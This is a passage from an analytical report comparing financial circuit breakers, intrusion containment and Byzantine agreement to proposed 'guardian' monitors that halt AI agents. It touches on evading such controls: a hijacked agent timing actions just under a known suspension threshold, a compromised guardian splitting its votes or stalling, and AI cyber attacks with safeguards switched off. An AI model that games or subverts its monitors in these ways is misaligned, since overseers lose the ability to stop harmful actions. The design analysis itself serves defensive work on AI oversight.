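| 2:41 | The steepest fall begins, and the E-mini loses more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of the morning's level, and trading pauses |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
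| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

The pause came from a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange called Stop Logic. Many traders leave stop orders, instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic halted trading if a cascade of stop orders would have moved the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about half a percent. For the next five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. It then held an auction, as it does at the start of each day, to find a single price at which to restart trading.

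Five seconds was too short for anyone to investigate, but it gave more buyers time to place orders. The market was short of buyers, and many of the missing ones were computers that could place an order in far less than five seconds. The fast traders who normally buy from a hurried seller and resell moments later could not absorb the fund's contracts by themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues found that such traders together never held more than about 6,000 contracts. After the pause, the auction matched the accumulated orders at one price instead of executing each sale at a worse price than the last. The price rose even though the original seller's program continued for about five more minutes.

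A single episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since the low price might have attracted buyers anyway. The pause also covered only futures, and many individual stocks and funds kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. A committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

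### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The stockbroker Knight Capital had no comparable safeguard on 1 August 2012. As the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains, a technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. The setting that switched on the new software also switched on a disused program on the eighth server. That program split customers' orders into smaller ones. It used to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had since moved the part that kept count, so it no longer stopped. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

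Almost all of those 45 minutes were reaction time. The first evidence had appeared before trading began, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the disused program. Staff did not act on the emails, which were not designed as alerts. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that worked properly, which activated the old program on those servers too.

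The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of roughly $2.5 million added each second. At that rate, an automatic stop tied to the limit would have triggered within about a second. Such a stop might also have caused some false halts, because the account held positions from other sources.

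A halt based on the whole market's price would have been much less useful. Knight's program bought some stocks and sold others in similar amounts, so a market index would have shown little of the error. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, and Knight bore the cost of the rest. An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that block orders beyond a preset limit. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken this rule. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

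### Price swings too fast for people

In 2010 and 2012, people at least had time to notice that something was wrong. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), Johnson, Zhao and colleagues looked for price swings that end before anyone can react. They published a later version as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). A swing counted if a stock's price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 percent in total, in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such swings between 2006 and 2011, or about 12 per trading day. Two of the swings they illustrate lasted 0.025 seconds, while a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

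The sizes of swings that lasted more than a second followed the same statistical pattern as ordinary large price movements, but the pattern no longer held when shorter swings were included. Johnson and colleagues concluded that at timescales below about a second, people drop out and machines trade only with each other. Programs that fast have to be simple, so many of them may use the same strategy and move the price together.

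Later work gives a more ordinary explanation for many of the swings. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that in at least 60 percent of cases, a single order caused the largest part of the price change. One large order from a person could do that without any feedback between machines. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) counted 526 swings in 100 stocks in 2014 and 1,461 in a similar set of stocks in 2021. Of the 2021 swings, 444 were in American Airlines shares on one day. In both years, the gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before a swing, and most swings came just after the market opened or closed. Both patterns suggest that prices jump when few orders are waiting, whether people or machines are trading.

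An alarm followed by a pause will usually come too late to stop a price swing that lasts 0.025 seconds, whatever its cause. An exchange can still reject trades beyond a certain price, because it checks the price before executing each trade. AI monitors that check an agent's action before it runs have the same advantage.

### The US rules today

US exchanges have applied a rule of this kind, called Limit Up-Limit Down, to individual stocks since 2013. They set a price band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For large companies' shares that cost more than $3, the band extends 5 percent in each direction. For most other stocks above $3 it extends 10 percent, and cheaper stocks have wider bands, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. The bands for large companies double in width for the last 25 minutes of the trading day, when prices normally move more, according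 to an NYSE fact sheet.

The exchanges do not execute trades outside the band. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to the bottom of the band, traders have 15 seconds to buy the shares on offer there or cancel those offers. If any of those offers remain, the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and the LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint rulebook, allows it to extend the pause by another five. The same rule applies in reverse at the top of the band. The price limit takes effect at once, so the exchange can wait 15 seconds before pausing trading.

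A steady fall can stay within the band because the five-minute average falls along with the price. If a stock trades at an even pace and loses 1.5 percent a minute, its price stays a little under 4 percent below the average. It could lose 14 percent in ten minutes without touching a 5 percent band.

A second set of rules halts the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls too far below the previous day's close.

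| Fall in the S&P 500 | Length of the halt |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15 minutes |
| 13 percent | 15 minutes |
| 20 percent | Rest of the day |

The two shorter halts do not apply at or after 3:25 p.m., near the end of the trading day. These rules compare the index with a fixed price, so they also catch a slow fall if it affects the whole market.

The exchanges reviewed 2025 and found no need to recalibrate the single-stock bands, according to the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*. The main change in 2026 is the addition of price bands for overnight trading, which some exchanges plan to offer. The SEC has approved the bands, which cover 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. Eastern time. The exchanges expected preparations for the longer hours to begin on 6 December 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026). The LULD Plan's *LULD Overnight Submission Letter*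 explains that the first bands are provisional and that the exchanges will use them while collecting data to set permanent ones. Overnight markets have few traders, and Henrichs and colleagues found sudden swings most common under those conditions.

### Three tests of the rules

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese share prices, US markets opened with far more sellers than buyers. The single-stock rule triggered 1,278 halts in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like a single stock). Most of the halts were in these funds. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell 26 percent, although the index was down only about 5 percent.

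The halts probably contributed to this. Traders work out what a fund is worth from the prices of the stocks in it. When some of those stocks had not opened or were not trading, traders could not price the fund reliably or protect themselves against a loss, so many stopped buying. Some funds reopened, fell and halted again several times. Guardians could cause similar trouble by halting agents whose work other agents depend on. In the earlier example of agents producing a financial report, if a guardian stopped the agent that extracts the figures, the agent that looks for trends might go on working with incomplete figures.

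China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. It paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5 percent, and closed the market for the day when the fall reached 7 percent. On the breaker's first day, 4 January 2016, the index fell 5 percent and trading paused. The fall reached 7 percent within about seven minutes of the restart. On 7 January, it reached 7 percent only about two minutes after the restart, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

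The US market-wide rules halted trading for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent. The index did not go on to fall 13 percent on any of those days, but it closed 12 percent down on 16 March and reached its lowest point a week later. A pause could not have prevented that decline, because the news justified lower prices. In 2010 there had been no such news, and the price recovered as soon as buyers returned. The exchanges later reviewed the four halts and concluded that they had worked as intended.

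### The magnet effect

Many commentators blamed China's experience on the magnet effect, in which an approaching halt speeds up the fall that triggers it. An investor who wants to sell today and fears that the market will close has a reason to sell at once. If enough investors do so, they push the price to a threshold it would not otherwise have reached. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model how a circuit breaker could make large price movements more likely in this way.

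China's thresholds were also very close together, which could explain part of the result without any magnet effect. Suppose that prices move at random after the first halt, with a standard deviation of 4 percent for the rest of the day. The index would then fall another 2 points, enough to trigger China's second halt, in about 62 percent of cases. It would fall another 6 points, the distance between the first two US thresholds, in only about 13 percent.

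However, chance is a poor explanation for the speed of the fall on 7 January. In the same calculation, a typical movement over two minutes is about 0.4 percent, so a drop of 2 points would be extraordinary. Investors rushing to sell before the market closed or orders that had built up during the 15-minute pause could have caused it, but we can't distinguish these explanations from prices alone.

Evidence from other markets is mixed. In 2003, Cho, Russell and colleagues reported that stock prices in Taiwan, which then had a daily price limit of 7 percent, rose faster as they approached the upper limit. They found only weak evidence of a similar acceleration near the lower limit, where a panic would show. The US exchanges' review of March 2020 found little sign of a magnet effect. The US rule may give investors less reason to rush, since the first two halts last only 15 minutes and the one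 that closes the market is set 13 percentage points below the first.

Misbehaving agents could produce a similar effect. If a hijacked agent can tell that a guardian will suspend it after, say, ten suspicious payments, it may make the ninth as large as possible. Keeping the threshold secret or varying it would make this harder, but would also make it harder for honest operators to avoid false halts.

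### AI traders in a simulated crash

Wang and Saxena's simulated market crashed when 400 AI agents read the same fake headline. They also tested how such agents affect a crash with a different cause. Their market trades one stock with a true value of $100. Value traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above. One large trader then sells 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without any AI agents, the price falls 9.2 percent and recovers within minutes, much as it did in the 2010 flash crash.

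The researchers then added agents that each hold 300 shares and make a decision every four minutes. They had set the agents' behavior by showing real language models a range of prices, headlines and losses and recording how often each model sold. With 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek's V4 Flash, the fall grew from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. These agents tended to sell when the price had dropped and they were losing money, so they sold during the crash. Agents based on Gemini 3.5 Flash deepened the fall only to 10.8 percent. Those based on GPT-5.6 Luna, which did not trade on price changes alone, made no difference.

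Faster agents made the crash worse. When the DeepSeek agents made a decision every minute instead of every four, the price fell 35.9 percent, because the value traders had less time to absorb each wave of sales. With a mixture of all three models, the price fell 12.8 percent.

Wang and Saxena also added the US single-stock pause to the simulation. The pause did not trigger in any of 300 runs with a fake headline, because the agents sold over four minutes and the five-minute average fell with the price. In the crash caused by the large seller, the pause triggered twice per run, but the DeepSeek agents still deepened the fall to 12.9 percent.

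A simpler rule worked better. It froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell unusually far within one minute, without waiting for a language model to decide. With this rule, the fall returned to 9.2 percent, the same as without the agents. The rule also caused some false halts. In an hour without any shock, it stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and the Gemini agents 2.4 times. A looser threshold reduced this to 0.2 and 1.5 while keeping most of the protection.

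The rule's action mattered as much as its speed. A limit that stopped an agent from trading after a 3 percent loss kept the agents from deepening the crash. When the limit instead sold the agent's shares, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales pushed more agents past their own limits. The Chicago exchange's five-second pause was meant to interrupt this same cascade of stop orders.

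The simulation makes recovery easier than it might be in practice, because its value traders always know what the stock is worth and never run out of money, and every agent obeys the freeze. Real agents may not have such a freeze. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for AI trading agents and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. One widely used design needs more than four minutes to make a decision. By September 2026, the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade. In a version of the simulated market with five times the depth, 1,500 agents, about one percent of the number of Robinhood's agent accounts, were enough for a fake headline to cause a crash in every run.

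### What a successful halt requires

A market halt needs a quantity that a computer can measure immediately and that moves when something goes wrong. For an exchange, this is the price, which reflects everybody's trades. Even in finance, the price is sometimes the wrong quantity. In Knight's case, the firm's own position showed the problem far more clearly. AI agents on the open internet have no equivalent of the price. A count of payments may reveal one attack and miss another, and no single number would capture theft, deletion and deception together. Proposed circuit breakers for AI agents therefore need different triggers for different activities.

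A halt also requires a place from which someone can stop everyone. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so a single pause stopped it, while stocks, which trade in many places, kept falling. Agents on the open internet are even more scattered. A company that provides a model can close its own customers' accounts, as Anthropic did during the espionage campaign, but it cannot control an agent that uses a competitor's model or one that its operator has downloaded. Some activities do depend on more centralized services. For example, an agent that pays by card has to use a payment network, which can refuse the payment whatever model the agent runs on.

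Exchanges can also correct part of the damage afterwards. After the 2010 flash crash, they cancelled trades made at prices 60 percent or more away from the earlier price and let the rest stand. Operators of AI agents can similarly restore deleted files from a backup, but some of an agent's actions cannot be undone.

Finally, something has to improve during the halt. In 2010, the market needed buyers, and enough of them could arrive in five seconds. If agents are spreading a harmful instruction among themselves, a pause alone brings in nothing to counteract it. The agents will resume spreading the instruction when the pause ends unless somebody has found and removed it. A pause for AI agents therefore has to last as long as the repair, which may take hours or days.

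## Automated containment of computer intrusions

A company with an intruder in its network can disconnect one laptop or one account while everybody else keeps working, whereas a market-wide halt stops everyone at once. Security software has done this for years without waiting for a person, which makes it the closest existing equivalent of a guardian with permission to act.

### From first signal to isolated machine

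Suppose somebody steals an employee's password and plants a malicious program on the employee's laptop. A sensor on the laptop records that a text document has started a command-line program, which documents rarely do. A few minutes later, the login service records a sign-in from a country the employee has never visited, and a file server records the same account opening hundreds of folders. Each event could be innocent, and a large company logs thousands like them every day. The software therefore groups events that involve the same account or machine into one incident. It scores the incident by how strongly the combination suggests an attack, and often by how important the affected machines are.

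If the score is high enough, the software can isolate the laptop, cutting every network connection except the one to the security system, so that staff can still examine the laptop and reconnect it later. It can also disable the employee's account and revoke any credentials the intruder may have copied, such as passwords, keys and login tokens.

Isolating a laptop may not stop an intruder who has already moved to another computer. Disabling the account may not remove the intruder either, because many services issue a token at login and do not check the account again until the token expires. Microsoft's access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes by default, so the reaction time can be an hour longer than the time recorded in the software's log. Kutscher reports that intruders now collect long-lived tokens and steal keys from software suppliers to get into their customers' systems. Disabling a customer's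 employee accounts does not block a stolen key that the supplier still accepts.

Companies choose for themselves which of these steps need a person's approval, but a common division looks like this:

| Step | Who usually decides |
|---|---|
| Grouping and scoring signals | Software |
| Blocking a file already known to be malicious | Software |
| Isolating an ordinary laptop or ending a user's sessions | Software if the score is high, otherwise a person |
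| Isolating a server or disabling an administrator's account | Usually a person |
| Resetting every password or disconnecting the whole company | A person |

### Why people keep the larger decisions

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defended this caution in NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). Martin (2026) summarises the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking agent gets clear feedback because a break-in either works or fails, but a defending agent often gets none. If nothing bad happens after it changes a firewall rule, the rule may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack. A failed break-in also does the attacker little harm, while a bad firewall rule can disable the business it was supposed to protect. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive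 action and answer for it.

Taken literally, that would rule out automatically isolating laptops, which many companies already accept. Chismon more practically suggests judging each automated action by its reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the result is and whether staff can reverse it. Isolating one laptop does well on all five criteria, while isolating a hospital's patient records does badly on most. Pausing an AI agent is usually easy to reverse, but its effects on other agents may be hard to predict.

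The NCSC nevertheless plans to automate much more. In its proposed Cyber Shield, AI agents controlled by separate organisations would share information to detect and contain intruders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. The system would also block known malicious sites nationwide. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* explains that the NCSC wants the system because attackers moving at machine speed leave less time for detection and response. The proposal is one of the closest government plans to ALIGN's network of guardians, but it is still only a plan. The NCSC admits to "significant delivery challenges", and Chismon says that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive actions safe enough to rely on.

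### How long detection and containment take

Automatic isolation can start only after detection, which took a median of 14 days in Mandiant's investigations. According to Kutscher, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases in 2025, up from 43 percent in 2024. In the rest, they learned of the intrusion from outsiders, such as the police, or from the attackers' ransom note.

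In some of the slowest cases, intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in companies' networks for nearly 400 days. They installed it on devices such as network appliances, which cannot run the usual security sensors. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discovered the program, they could no longer see how it had arrived.

Mandiant's cases probably make detection look slower than it is overall, because companies hire investigators after a serious breach. An attack that software stops on the first laptop rarely becomes a Mandiant case.

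Figures for containment are less consistent, and most come from companies that sell security products. In IBM's 2025 survey of breached organisations, containing a breach took an average of 60 days after its discovery. Microsoft advertises that its software automatically disrupts ransomware attacks in an average of three minutes. The figures differ partly because IBM counts until the organisation has restored service, while Microsoft counts until its software has interrupted the attack. Microsoft's average also excludes attacks its software never noticed.

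The average or median containment time can hide the intrusions that do most of the damage. If a company contains nine intrusions in ten minutes each and a tenth in ten days, its median is ten minutes and its average is about a day. A guardian's operator would learn more from the slowest five percent of responses than from either number, especially if attackers can choose when to strike.

Attackers seem to prefer times when fewer people are at work, though less strongly than the usual statistic suggests. Sophos, a security company, reported in 2025 that criminals launched 83 percent of ransomware outside business hours. But business hours of ten hours a day, five days a week, cover only 30 percent of the week, so 70 percent of attacks launched at random times would fall outside them. The delay in human response is a bigger problem than the attackers' preference. An alarm at six on Friday evening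 may wait 62 hours for someone who starts work at eight on Monday, while automatic isolation is just as fast at the weekend.

### AI systems that repair software

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched widely used open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. Together the systems found 54 of these flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They submitted a fix in 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about $152 per task.

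DARPA's result of 45 minutes is quick for software repair, which can take people weeks, but slow for containment, since the average criminal intruder needs only 29 minutes to move to a second computer. The 45 minutes also exclude the time users need to install the fix. The result is good evidence that AI can remove weaknesses before an attack, but DARPA did not test whether AI can stop an intruder who is already inside.

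### AI attackers against AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested that more directly in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026). A cyber range is a practice network that people or AI agents can attack safely. The attacker was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an hour to capture "flags", pieces of data that prove it has broken into a computer. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics, the company that employs most of the researchers.

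| Defence | Flags captured, 6 computers | Flags captured, 30 computers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one computer | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One defender on every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One central defender with access to all computers | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A single local defender failed because it protected only its own server. In the smaller network, it secured its web server within five minutes, so the attacker used the same flaw on an undefended server next to it. Defending the whole network worked and did not require many defenders. On the larger network, a central defender running Claude cost $1.31, compared with $63 for 30 separate ones.

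The defenders won mainly by closing weaknesses before the attacker could use them. They finished their initial work in 3 to 15 minutes, while an unopposed attacker needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag. The fastest intruder CrowdStrike recorded moved on to another system after 27 seconds, and one that fast would have done so before the defenders finished.

The zeros for the larger network also had a drawback, because the defenders there set every firewall to refuse connections by default, which made all the servers unreachable. The trial counted captured flags but not legitimate users who could no longer work. One defender locked itself out of the server it was protecting because it blocked all connections before adding the exceptions it needed.

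On more realistic networks, where the defenders had a 30-minute head start, the results varied. In a simulated military-intelligence network, defence cut the number of computers the attacker controlled from all 16 to none. In a company network, Claude as defender cut the number of compromised computers by 45 percent and slowed the attacker by two-thirds. The smaller model detected the attacker there ten times as fast as Claude did, but it failed to replace stolen passwords and locked itself out, so the attacker took 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defence.

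*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* gives the defenders full knowledge of the network and administrator passwords, while the attacker has to explore. Real defenders should have this advantage too, though many companies lack an accurate list of their own computers.

Attackers have improved since those trials. The UK's AI Security Institute built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so customers using the public versions should find this much harder. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Antipov's *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший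 киберполигон AISI* (2026).

Five hours is over 600 times ALIGN's longest target response time. Recognising the attack matters far more than reacting quickly, as in the espionage campaign that used Claude.

Defenders may also gain time by diverting an attacker instead of disconnecting it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments that lured AI attackers into an isolated copy of a system. In some runs, an AI responder added new bait during the attack. In one experiment, the attacker's traffic continued for a median of about 25 minutes after confirmation. But the attacker had a fixed time budget, so this does not show how long a decoy could occupy an attacker without a deadline. Diverting a legitimate user by mistake also does harm, because the user might do real work in the fake system.

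### When the response causes the outage

Attackers can exploit the automatic response itself. Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the employees' usernames can lock them all out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. An attacker can also make hostile traffic appear to come from a business partner, so that an automatic rule blocks that partner.

One safeguard is to limit how many computers the software may isolate in an hour before a person has to approve more. The limit caps the damage if the software raises a false alarm or is tricked, but it also helps a fast attack. With a limit of 50 computers an hour, a worm that doubled as quickly as Slammer would infect more than the software could isolate without approval in about 48 seconds.

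People also cause outages when they cannot tell how far an intruder has got. In May 2021, criminals infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for five days as a precaution. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports that European governments took websites offline in October 2026 after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Better information about which systems were safe might have allowed smaller shutdowns in both cases.

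### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The largest outage of this kind was caused by a faulty update from a security company, with no attacker involved. CrowdStrike's sensor runs deep inside Windows, where it can stop malicious programs and is hard for them to switch off. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its sensors a small file with new rules for recognising attacks. The file required 21 input values, but the sensor supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

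CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had affected 8.5 million computers, more than a hundred times as many as Slammer infected. Slammer had to search for vulnerable machines, but CrowdStrike already had a trusted connection to each of these computers, and its sensors installed the file automatically.

Repairing the computers took far longer than spreading the file. Withdrawing the file did not help most of the crashed computers, because they crashed again before they could download a correction. Staff had to start many of them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike said that about 97 percent of its Windows sensors were working again by 25 July, six days after the file was released.

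The company normally let customers delay new versions of the sensor itself, but it sent files of this type to everyone at once because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. After the failure, it began to release them in stages. If the first stage covers one percent of computers for an hour, a fatal error crashes about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99 percent wait an hour for protection, and Slammer reached nearly all its victims within ten minutes.

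ALIGN has the same risk because its global layer updates the rules for all guardians. A bad rule could disable every guardian at once or make them all isolate the same innocent agents. Using guardians from several suppliers would limit such failures, provided they do not all install the same rules.

### The shortage of responders

After automatic containment, people still have to find out what the intruder took, remove any hidden access and restore the systems. In autumn 2026, too few people were available to do this work. In a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, carried by Claims Journal, many reported 30 to 100 percent more breaches in October than a year earlier or than in the rest of 2026. On 29 October, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks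 surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a weekend in November when companies called for help with AI-enabled attacks and the response firms had no capacity left.

Some firms saw no surge. Sophos and Huntress said their October counts were level with the previous year's, and Rapid7 found an increase in minor intrusions but not in severe ones.

Even a moderate increase can produce very long waits. In a simple queue, where cases arrive at random and one team handles them in turn,

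average wait = average length of a case × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the team is busy. A team that is busy 70 percent of the time makes a new victim wait for 2.3 times the length of an average case. If 30 percent more cases arrive, the team is busy 91 percent of the time and the wait rises to about ten times the length of a case. If 50 percent more arrive, the team never catches up.

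By the same formula, the wait in the 91 percent example would fall from ten case lengths to about one and a half if software handled a third of the cases by itself and those cases were of average length. Minor intrusions are the easiest to automate, and they are also the ones that increased at Rapid7. But guardians that pass every alarm to a person would lengthen the queue.

Attackers may have a similar bottleneck. Sygnia's chief executive said that when one company tried to pay a ransom, the criminals replied that they were too busy and asked it to wait.

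### Does speed favour the attacker?

If Chismon is right, attackers could keep their advantage for a long time, because it comes from clearer feedback and fewer responsibilities, neither of which a defender gains from a faster model. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that the advantage will be temporary. It cites hacking tools of the 2000s such as Metasploit, which attackers used first and security teams then adopted to test their own systems. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, is less confident. He argues in Computer Weekly that AI casts doubt on the old assumption that defenders can usually put advanced code to good use too.

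The RUSI argument is strongest for finding and fixing flaws, where both sides can use the same tools and defenders can start early. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. The argument is weaker once an intruder is inside, because even if both sides have equally good models, only the defender has to keep the business running. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* mentions an earlier hacking contest between AI agents in which neither side had a statistically significant advantage, but a contest does not account for the harm a defender could cause by disconnecting a hospital.

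The NCSC's main reply is that most victims do not need to match the attackers' speed. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that established good practice could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen by late November 2026. The attackers' tools exploited familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten keys. An agent can now find such a key in minutes, but its speed does not help if the company has already deleted the key. The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later ones may be quieter.

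This is convincing about the attacks of 2026, but it has two weaknesses as a forecast. First, cheap agents can make many more attempts. If good practice stops 99 percent of attacks and the number of attacks grows tenfold, ten times as many still succeed. Second, the NCSC's evidence comes from attackers who mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access, while the models that broke into Zero Energy were among the strongest available and got past better than ordinary defences.

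The NCSC responded to that result within a day. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This is ordinary good practice on a much shorter deadline. To meet it, an organisation that tests each fix for a week before installing it would have to accept more risk of breaking its own systems, as CrowdStrike's customers unknowingly did in 2024.

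## Getting several guardians to agree and act

In the cyber range experiments, one central defender protected 30 computers as well as 30 separate defenders did, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But one bad decision by that defender, or one attacker who takes it over, can shut down the whole network. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring a quorum, a set number of guardians that must agree before any of them takes drastic action.

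Agreement adds time because the guardian that raises the alarm must send its evidence to the others, which must judge it and then learn each other's verdicts. The group also has to wait for its slower members. Suppose each of ten guardians answers within two seconds 95 percent of the time, and their delays are unrelated. All ten answer within two seconds in only 60 percent of cases, but at least seven do so in 99.9 percent. A group can therefore act much sooner if it doesn't require unanimity.

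### The Byzantine generals problem

If an attacker controls one of the guardians, it can send different messages to different colleagues. One of them might then isolate an agent while another goes on sending it work. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe the difficulty as a story about generals camped around an enemy city. They communicate only by messenger, and some of them are traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and a solution has to guarantee two things:

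- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

To hold a vote, each general takes a turn as commander and sends out his own opinion.

Three generals cannot solve this problem if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the other lieutenant tells him the order was to retreat. Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the messages look the same in both cases. If the other lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack, so he has to attack whenever he sees these messages. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who receives an order to retreat has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

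Tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f were enough, three generals could each simulate f generals and so reach agreement with one traitor among them, which is impossible. Four guardians can therefore tolerate one traitor, and ten can tolerate three.

Digital signatures make agreement easier because everyone can check who wrote a message and whether anyone has altered it. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that 2f + 1 guardians are enough when messages are signed. A guardian that signs two contradictory messages is exposed once the others compare them. That comparison still takes time, so signatures reduce the number of guardians needed but not the number of steps. A signature also proves only who sent a verdict, so a guardian under an attacker's control can still sign a false one.

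### A vote among four guardians

Suppose guardians A, B, C and D vote on whether to isolate an agent, and three votes are enough. They don't use signatures, and an attacker controls D. The vote goes as follows:

1. A raises the alarm and sends the agent's record to the others.
2. Each guardian judges the record. A and B want to isolate the agent, and C does not.
3. Each guardian sends its verdict to the other three. D tells A "isolate" but tells B and C "leave alone".
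4. Each guardian passes on the verdicts it has received.
5. For each colleague, a guardian compares the verdict it received directly with the two reports from the others and accepts the majority version.

Without step 4, A would count three votes for isolation and act, while B would count only two and do nothing. After step 4, A knows that D told both B and C "leave alone", so it records D's vote that way. B and C do the same. All three honest guardians now count two votes for isolation, which is not enough, so none of them acts. D could also lie in step 4 about how C voted, but A has heard C's vote directly and B's report confirms it.

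The messages in steps 1, 3 and 4 each take one network delay. If a delay is 0.1 seconds, a reasonable figure for guardians on different continents, the messages take 0.3 seconds in total. At the speeds of the AI monitors described earlier, the whole vote, including judging time, takes about 0.45 seconds if the guardians give bare verdicts, 1.9 seconds if they also give reasons, and over 33 seconds if they reason at length. Judging therefore takes longer than communicating unless the guardians give bare verdicts.

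D can also slow the vote by not responding. If the three honest guardians agree, they can finish without D. If they disagree, they have to wait for a time limit to expire, and that limit must be long enough for a slow but honest guardian to respond. With a five-second limit, D could more than double the length of a vote that would otherwise take 1.9 seconds.

Larger groups need more messages to agree. With Lamport and colleagues' method for unsigned messages, four guardians need 9 messages to share one verdict, while ten guardians with up to three false members need 3,609. Later methods need far fewer, but a single step in which 1,000 guardians all contact each other still takes about a million messages. ALIGN allows one to three seconds for a vote, which might be enough for the messages and a short verdict, but not for the monitor that takes 33 seconds.

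### Why a deadline cannot guarantee agreement

Time limits work only if honest guardians' messages normally arrive within them. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that when messages may take arbitrarily long, no method can guarantee a decision if even one member of the network might stop working. This is true even if nobody lies and every message eventually arrives.

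When one guardian goes silent, the others cannot tell whether it has crashed or is just slow. They may wait forever for it, but if they decide without it, its message may already have reached one of them and led that guardian to a different decision.

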